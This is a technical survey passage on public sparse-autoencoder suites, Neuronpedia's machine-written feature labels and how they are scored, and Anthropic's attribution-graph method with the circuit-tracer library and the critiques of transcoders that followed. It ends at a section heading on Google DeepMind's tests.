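| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, some transcoders | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders | SlimPajama, a public collection |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, all five sizes | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders | Google's own, plus public chat prompts |
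| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Alibaba's own |

Llama Scope covers only one model size, but outsiders can obtain the text it was trained on. If they suspect that an odd latent reflects this text rather than the model, they can search the text for the cause.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, about nine months after its technical report on Gemma 3. The suite covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that producing the suite required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. That is about five times as much data as the first suite required. The licence is again Creative Commons Attribution 4.0.

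For every layer of each model, users can choose between widths of about 16,000 and 256,000, and between target L0s of 10 and 100. In four selected layers of each model, the residual stream SAEs have up to a million latents. The suite also includes components that span several layers, for features that the model builds gradually.

The first suite had SAEs for only one chat model, in three of its layers. The new suite has a version of every component for the chat model of each size. McDougall's team took the SAEs for the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and trained them further on the chat models' answers to public prompts. Earlier work by Google DeepMind researchers had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version, so the team did not need to train the chat SAEs from scratch.

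The team also used Matryoshka training. According to the announcement, this helped the SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixed certain flaws found in the first suite, but the technical paper lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs solve feature splitting. A separate penalty on overactive latents had a clearer effect. An aggressive version eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues had some reason to remove the most frequent latents, because rarer ones scored as slightly more interpretable in their automated tests.

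Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of 544 TopK SAEs for seven models, with $K$ set to 50 or 100. The SAEs are divided into 14 groups, each with one SAE per layer. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, the team also trained wider dictionaries, up to 64 times the size of the residual stream.

*Qwen-Scope* presents latents as tools for building models as well as studying them. In one case, a model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by activation, found a very active one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. In another case, activating a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These are selected examples, and they don't show how often the method works or whether a simpler method would work as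 well.

Qwen's terms of use are stricter than Google's. One of its model cards gives a custom licence and forbids using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except in scientific research. It also forbids producing harmful information contrary to public order, good morals or "socialist core values", and users who break the rules automatically lose their authorisation. The card doesn't make clear how this applies to a researcher who steers a model towards toxic text to study it.

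### What a download includes

The most obvious benefit of a release is that outsiders do not have to train SAEs themselves. Before Qwen-Scope, for example, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) had to train its own for two Qwen3 models, using a public library's default settings, a sample of 10 billion tokens, and $K = 192$.

A public suite also lets different groups study the same latents. Each latent has a fixed number within its SAE, so a second team can load the SAE, test the first team's description of a latent and look for counterexamples. Two teams that trained their own SAEs would first have to work out whether any of their latents corresponded. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope supported research on hallucinations, on finding secrets that a model knows, and on training safer models. The MIB benchmark also used public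 SAEs in its comparison of latents with neurons.

Users of a released SAE have to accept its developers' training choices, some of which are easy to miss. Lieberum's team used sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen team discarded activations of extreme size, which were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. An SAE will still produce latent values for excluded inputs, even though it was not trained to reconstruct those inputs.

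Another limit is that Qwen-Scope has SAEs for a chat version of only one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and base-model SAEs for the other six. According to the Qwen model card, using the base SAEs on chat models is reasonable in most situations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* trained new SAEs for chat versions of Qwen3 to be closer to the systems people use. It also used public text and added the attention and MLP outputs, which Qwen-Scope omits. Changing these choices meant repeating much of the work that went into Qwen-Scope.

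Studies that use the same SAE share its errors, so agreement between them is not evidence that a latent is free of gaps left by absorption. Training a second SAE with different random starting weights is one way to see which latents recur, although a recurring latent may still have the wrong label. Gemma Scope 2 includes such repeats for one combination of width and L0 in each set of SAEs for the four selected layers. For any other combination, users have to train the second SAE themselves.

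## Neuronpedia and machine-written feature labels

A latent in a downloaded SAE has a number but no description. Someone has to find out what makes it fire, and Gemma Scope alone has more than 30 million latents. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a latent by its number. Language models have written most of its descriptions.

### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

The idea of such a browser is older than SAEs. Microscope, the website that the curve detector team pointed to, came out in 2020 and covered every neuron in the main layers of several vision models. OpenAI released it partly to spare others the hundreds of hours of GPU time it can take to produce the kind of images it shows. Each neuron also had its own web address, so if a researcher claimed that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detected cars, others could open its page and check, without wondering which of the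 five versions of InceptionV1 she meant.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon became a role-playing game in which players described neurons and a language model scored their descriptions. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, rebuilt the site for researchers working on SAEs. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported a year of funding from the charitable Long Term Future Fund. Decode Research now runs the site, and its backers include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

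Lin released the code as free software on 31 March 2025, along with about 4 terabytes of data on 11 models, so a research group can run a private copy with its own SAEs. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models and offered a search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Programs can also query the site, and in June 2025 Lin reported a record of 100,000 requests in a day. The site also hosts attribution graphs. Neurons were its original subject, and in November 2026 it added 8.6 million of them from nine models.

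### One latent's page

Latent 16355 is one of 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia built the latent's page by running the model on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The page also gives the hook name, `blocks.24.hook_resid_post`.

A latent's page normally shows the passages on which it fired most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted. These real examples are a small and unusual selection. Latent 16355 fired on 0.876% of tokens, or about 41,000 times in the sample, which is too many to read. A histogram of activations shows how many of these firings were weak, but not whether the weak ones have the same meaning as the strong ones. Cammarata had sorted photographs from the whole range of activations to answer that question for a curve detector. On Neuronpedia, a user can quickly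 look for counterexamples by typing in a sentence and seeing whether the latent fires.

The page also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes. The usual calculation multiplies the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that converts the residual stream into logits, leaving out some rescaling:

$$\text{token scores} = d_i\,W_U.$$

For latent 16355, the ten highest scores all belong to single capital letters, such as M, F and Q. That would make sense for mathematical text, where the next token is often the name of a variable. The lowest scores belong to unrelated fragments such as "métallique" and "marinho". The calculation includes only the direction's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. This omission matters more for a latent in layer 2 than for one in layer 24, near the end of the model.

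Some lists are much clearer than others, as three latents from Gemma 2 2B show:

| Latent | Tokens it promotes most | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, number 68 | `[`, `([`, `=[` and other opening brackets | 0.574% |
| Layer 24, number 16355 | M, F, Q and other capital letters | 0.876% |
| Layer 20, number 2878 | "and", "to", "for", "has" | 2.132% |

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often a latent's list of output tokens forms a coherent group. On average across layers, only 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed their three tests. These shares depend on thresholds they chose after inspecting examples, but an intervention supports the distinction between latents that passed and those that failed. Switching off a latent that had passed usually changed the logit of its top token far more than switching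 off a comparable latent that had failed. A latent that fails may still do something useful, such as changing what an attention head looks for, but one cannot tell this from a list of output tokens.

The steering control lets a user add a latent's direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength while the model writes. If the text changes, the direction can affect the output. But the change does not show what the latent normally does, because the chosen strength may be one the latent never reaches on ordinary text.

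Latent 16355 has three labels: "definitions and mathematical notation in text" from GPT-4o mini, "Mathematical symbols and expressions" from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and "mathematical notation", followed by examples, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three describe mathematical notation, but they differ on whether to include definitions. The same method produced both Gemini labels, so the similarity of the three labels is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if all three were independent.

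### How a language model writes and scores a label

Cammarata, who had seen afterimages from labelling so many curves, later had the idea of giving such work to GPT-4. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and collect passages that strongly activate the neuron.
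2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the score.

One resulting label, which The Decoder quotes, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. According to *Model Behavior*, an article on the technology site Hackster, about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had highly accurate labels. Polysemantic neurons are probably part of the reason, since one short phrase cannot describe several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to solve this with several cooperating agents.

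*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence. It checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts its label described and no others, and intervened on the neurons to see whether they affected how the model handled the labelled concept. Even these labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

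Current methods follow the same outline but usually sample more widely. In the version used at Google DeepMind, the labelling model sees the strongest examples, others from each level of activation, and some passages that don't activate the latent. It then estimates how strongly the latent activates on each of a set of new passages. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the real values, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the model ranks the passages perfectly and about 0 if it guesses.

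Predicting a number for every token, as Bills and colleagues did, is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from the research group EleutherAI, introduced cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model uses a label to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

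Labelling set-ups are typically small. *Group-SAE* (2024) tested 64 latents from each dictionary and showed the labelling model 20 passages of 32 tokens per latent, half of which made the latent fire. Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote and scored the labels, so if it misinterpreted a latent in the same way at both stages, the mistake would not show up in the score.

### How labels fail

Some labels miss what a latent does because the labelling method concentrates on the tokens where the latent fires. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a latent that fires just before the number 8. Neuronpedia's older method, adapted from that of Bills and colleagues, worked this way and labelled the latent "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lin's newer method also lists the tokens that come next, and it produced "say 8". It also gives the labelling model the output tokens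 that the latent promotes, which for another latent replaced a muddled label about locations, politics and code with "cities". Lin warned that the new method might miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, though he had not yet found a case.

A label can also fit only the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and takes them as a sign that most of its labels are faithful. But it also found that labels based on the top examples, which often came from one or a few languages, missed weaker activations in others. A label can miss many activations and still have an accuracy near 0.75. For example, if a latent fires on ten of 20 test passages, four of them strongly, a label that covers only the strong cases gets 14 of the 20 right, an accuracy of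 0.70, but misses six of the ten passages on which the latent fires.

Labels that are too broad are harder to catch. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens, and its label fits all of these plus another 4% of tokens on which the latent is silent. In ordinary text, the latent is silent on four out of five tokens that fit the label. But on a test with equal numbers of firing and randomly chosen silent tokens, the label is correct for all the firing tokens and about 96% of the silent ones, so its accuracy is 98%. Accuracy is a poor measure on ordinary text too, because predicting that this latent never fires would be correct 99% of the time.

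*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether scores fall, as they should, when someone removes some of the inputs that a label covers or adds wrong ones. Many common scores failed, which the paper attributes to this imbalance between inputs that make a neuron fire and inputs that don't. Failing these checks is a reason not to rely on a score, though the paper notes that passing them does not prove a score is good.

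Different tests can also disagree about the same label. EleutherAI's paper describes one latent in Gemma 2 9B whose label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and only 0.43 on detection. The scoring model identified the right tokens when they were highlighted but did not predict that the latent would fire in those passages. Another label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 when the model had to predict activations. A single published score would have hidden the disagreement in either case. Replacing these tests with human raters is not easy because crowd-sourced ratings can be noisy and expensive, as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes.

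### Weighting by frequency

Researchers often judge a whole dictionary by the average score of its labels, counting every latent equally. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this can be misleading, because some latents fire thousands of times as often as others. They recommended also weighting each score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which the latent fires:

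$$\text{plain average} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted average} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The weighted version estimates how interpretable a latent is likely to be if someone runs the model on ordinary text and picks one of the latents that activate.

Their extreme example is a dictionary of 100,000 latents for activations with 1,000 dimensions. In it, 99,000 latents each fire on one word pair, such as "New York". The other 1,000 reconstruct the activation, firing on every token in ways that nobody can describe. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.99. But at most one word-pair latent fires on any token, while all 1,000 of the others do, so the weighted average is at most 0.001.

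Researchers would notice this dictionary at once, because its L0 would be about 1,000. A milder case, in which a few vague latents fire constantly among many clear but rare ones, is easier to miss. Smith and colleagues remark that when a user types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the latents that activate do not seem to match crisp explanations perfectly.

Weighting also has drawbacks. A latent for a rare but dangerous subject barely affects the weighted average, and the weights depend on the text, so the same dictionary can give different results on chat data and web pages. Smith and colleagues advise plotting both the weighted and unweighted averages.

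### A common store of labels

Supporters of a shared store argue for it much as OpenAI argued for Microscope. A link to a numbered latent lets readers check a claim immediately, and other groups can start from the existing labels instead of paying to write them again. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a project by five organisations in which four teams shared the building and testing of eleven types of transcoder. He doubts that one team could have covered as much so quickly. A public store can also outlast a company's own service. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presented an SAE with an interface and API. The company had withdrawn the interface and API by February 2026, but Neuronpedia still listed the SAE that November.

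The objection is that a label on a widely used site looks like an established fact, regardless of the evidence for it. For example, one latent for Gemma 3 27B has the label "for and let loops with j", and Neuronpedia displays "No Scores" beside it. People who search the site by meaning, or hover over a latent in an attribution graph, see the label before any evidence for it. A wrong label can therefore lead to the same mistake in many studies, or cause researchers to overlook a latent they needed.

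Neuronpedia shows the method and model behind each label, and anyone can generate another. In November 2025 it updated many Gemma Scope labels using a newer method, but the page for latent 16355 still shows the older label alongside the new ones. The labels work well for finding candidate latents. For anything that depends on a label being right, such as a detector for harmful requests, researchers still have to test the latent on weak activations and on cases where it should fire but might not.

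## Attribution graphs and the circuit-tracer library

A Neuronpedia page shows which texts make a latent fire, but not what made it fire on a particular prompt or which later latents it affected. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these connections. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which latents influenced later latents and the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and tested it on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

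### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a model. To connect latents on either side of an MLP layer, a researcher has to trace the influence through that layer's neurons, which are nonlinear, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study circuits that pass through MLP layers, and Ameisen's team built its graphs in much the same way.

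The team used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ holds the latents that read from it, the prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of that layer's MLP output is

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

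Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Its normalised error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder.

Letting latents write to several layers makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with latents in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

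### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, a figure Barez and colleagues cite in their survey. Ameisen's team tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so 50% is not the match rate for ordinary text. The figure also does not describe Claude 3.5 Haiku.

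A stand-in whose outputs differ this often from the original's cannot be used to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They also take the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each position) and the layer normalisation divisors from the original run and hold them fixed. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches all the original's activations and outputs on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

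### Tracing and pruning

With attention and normalisation frozen, each latent's effect on the input to a later latent is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A target's incoming edges add up to its value before the JumpReLU threshold. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 4 from a "Dallas" latent, 2 from a "state" latent, −1 from some other latent and 1 from an error node. Its value is then 6, and the researcher can say where each part came from, except for the part from the error node, which has no inputs to trace.

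Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas latent and 40% from an error node, while the Texas latent gets 75% from the token "Dallas" and 25% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the errors account for the remaining 0.55. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens, so here it is 0.45. In a comparison on one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

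Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. With the default setting, it typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers put latents that play similar roles into groups called supernodes. Ameisen's team did this by hand. For a prompt about an acronym, they grouped three latents for different uses of the word "digital", because only its first letter, D, mattered there.

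### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step path and a shortcut in the graph. In the two-step path, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which promote a group labelled "say Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The shortcut runs from Dallas to the answer without passing through Texas.

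The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing the latents' contributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They had finalised the labels and groups before seeing the results.

| Intervention | Effect on other groups | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" hardly changes | – |
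| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | – | Sacramento |

Lindsey's team took the California latents from the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because it shows that the model uses whichever state is present to choose the capital. Changes in the other groups are weaker evidence because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer agree with the graph. The team therefore gave most weight to changes in the output.

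In other cases the predictions were less exact. For 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the explanation because the model appeared to add 9 to itself for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

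### What the graphs miss

Lindsey's team estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the share was hard to quantify. The published cases are selected successes, and the team said even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention is a common cause of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An induction head would produce this by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why a head attended there. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the question but omits how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

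Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not tell what triggered the refusal. A graph omits inactive latents, even if the answer depends on their being suppressed. Some latents are also narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them.

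The team also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in the 18-layer model. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent. When the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The differences grew considerably over later layers. In the case studies, the team usually changed whole groups of latents and picked the layer where the effect was largest, which is an easier test than predicting the effect of any one latent at any layer.

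### The public library

Like Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a private model. On 29 May 2025, nine weeks after the papers, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds the same kind of graph for open models. It initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the company's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Hanna had earlier co-developed EAP-IG. Decode Research added circuit-tracer to Neuronpedia, so people can make a graph without writing code.

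The release relied on public work from other groups. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, and by default the library runs models through TransformerLens, with NNsight as an alternative. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, show the main steps, here in simplified form:

```
model  = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
prompt = "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of"
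graph  = attribute(model, prompt)
model.feature_intervention(prompt, [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)])
```

The last line sets latent 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at token position 3 and returns the new logits. Earlier feature-circuit software required a set of prompts and a measure of success, but circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for previous open-source work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library on Qwen3 models, and each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two to make.

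Researchers still have to interpret the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the nodes, and tests this method on 15 reference graphs from Hanna's work. The method produces useful annotations, but its grouping ignores each latent's layer and position and the flow of influence between latents.

### Replications in 2025

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a report on attribution graphs. By then, EleutherAI had written its own public library for the method, Goodfire had implemented it internally, and Neuronpedia users had generated over 7,000 graphs. The method's inventors helped write the report, so EleutherAI's and Goodfire's separate code is better evidence than the report's conclusions that other groups could reproduce the method.

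Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model, showed the same two-step reasoning. On "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated Texas latents and then "say Austin" latents, again alongside shortcuts. Llama 3.2 1B had latents that mark the end of a clause, and it used them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Researchers confirmed this by changing the latents, which changed how the model continued the sentence. According to the report, the behaviours in small models were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

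Goodfire's results differed more from earlier work. Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2 on the year-completion task from the ACDC tests, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some latents promoted larger numbers only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, while others did so for any starting year. One latent promoted even numbers after an odd one, which does not help with this task. The joint report attributes the narrow latents to the sparsity that training encourages, and suggests that comparing graphs for many prompts could give a more general picture.

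Graphs of addition raised a similar doubt, because they show separate latents for particular combinations of inputs, whereas other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warned that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. They also compared a graph to a trace of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

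On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally performed better than per-layer ones of similar total size, but not dramatically. They also take a lot of resources to train. Storing activations from every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes for 1 billion tokens, though the teams found ways to train without saving all the activations.

By 2026 the method had spread beyond text. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of protein sequences. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that also process images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another library for training cross-layer transcoders.

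### Neurons in disguise

Ameisen and colleagues had also built graphs from ordinary MLP neurons and found them clearly worse than graphs built from transcoders, though still usable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the need for trained latents. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. They also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, found small sets of neurons that link the city to the state, and changed the answer by steering those neurons.

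In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offered a possible explanation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Both had contributed to the 2025 joint report, and Piotrowski had co-written circuit-tracer. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Like a neuron, a transcoder latent reads from one direction and writes to another. They counted a latent as matching a neuron if the cosine similarities between their read directions and between their write directions were both above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

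In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron matches made up 5.9% of latents in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. But they fired far more often than other latents, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder, where the share was about 38%.

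Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, and slightly under half of those matched neurons. Most of the additional latents therefore depended on the starting weights.

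Even the complete transcoder is a poor guide to how the real MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. The alignment between their responses was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The latents that match neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while the other latents reached only 0.05.

Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the latent or neuron chosen as the best detector for each phrase fired most strongly on the phrase itself. The transcoder latents did so for 75.6% of the phrases, while the neurons almost never did. On a translation task, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each also had other meanings, and some transcoder latents combined neurons into a clearer signal for the colour. Gemma Scope's transcoders also gave higher replacement scores than neurons at the usual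 levels of sparsity.

The study mostly covers per-layer transcoders and leaves open whether the results hold for the cross-layer type used in Anthropic's papers. It also doesn't undermine tracing itself, since Ameisen's team had said the remaining steps would work with neurons.

### Missing steps and changed selections

Cross-layer transcoders may have a different fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same answers. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, because an early latent that writes the answer directly into a later layer can make the intermediate latent unnecessary. A LessWrong post about the work describes it as a one-week research sprint and reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies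 in real language models.

This fault would hide steps like the one from Dallas to Texas. Lindsey's team did find the Texas step, and confirmed it by swapping in California, which changed the real model's answer. The direct path from Dallas to Austin in the same graph is less certain, because the transcoder could have created part of it by merging two steps.

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested what graphs predict when a researcher switches off one latent. Li studied graphs between TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Such a graph assumes that the same latents stay selected in the next layer, but a small change in their scores can alter the selection. Suppose $K = 2$ and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the third is off. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8 and raises the third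 to 2.95:

| Latent | Before | Graph's prediction | Actual value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 2.95 |

On five public pairs of SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each latent's score and then selects the top $K$ again. On one pair for Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

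Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put both graphs' predicted latent values back into the model and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb form over 4,893 interventions. The average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on or off produce a larger change than the model itself makes. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error normally cancels the excess, but the test left that correction out.

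Li's figures do not transfer directly to Anthropic's graphs. With an SAE that used plain ReLU, whose latents switch on gradually, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which also switches latents on abruptly, but Li did not measure its error. Rerunning the affected part of the model is a safer way to find out what a single intervention does to the latents. It was also faster in Li's timings on a data-centre graphics card, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

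## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its change of priorities

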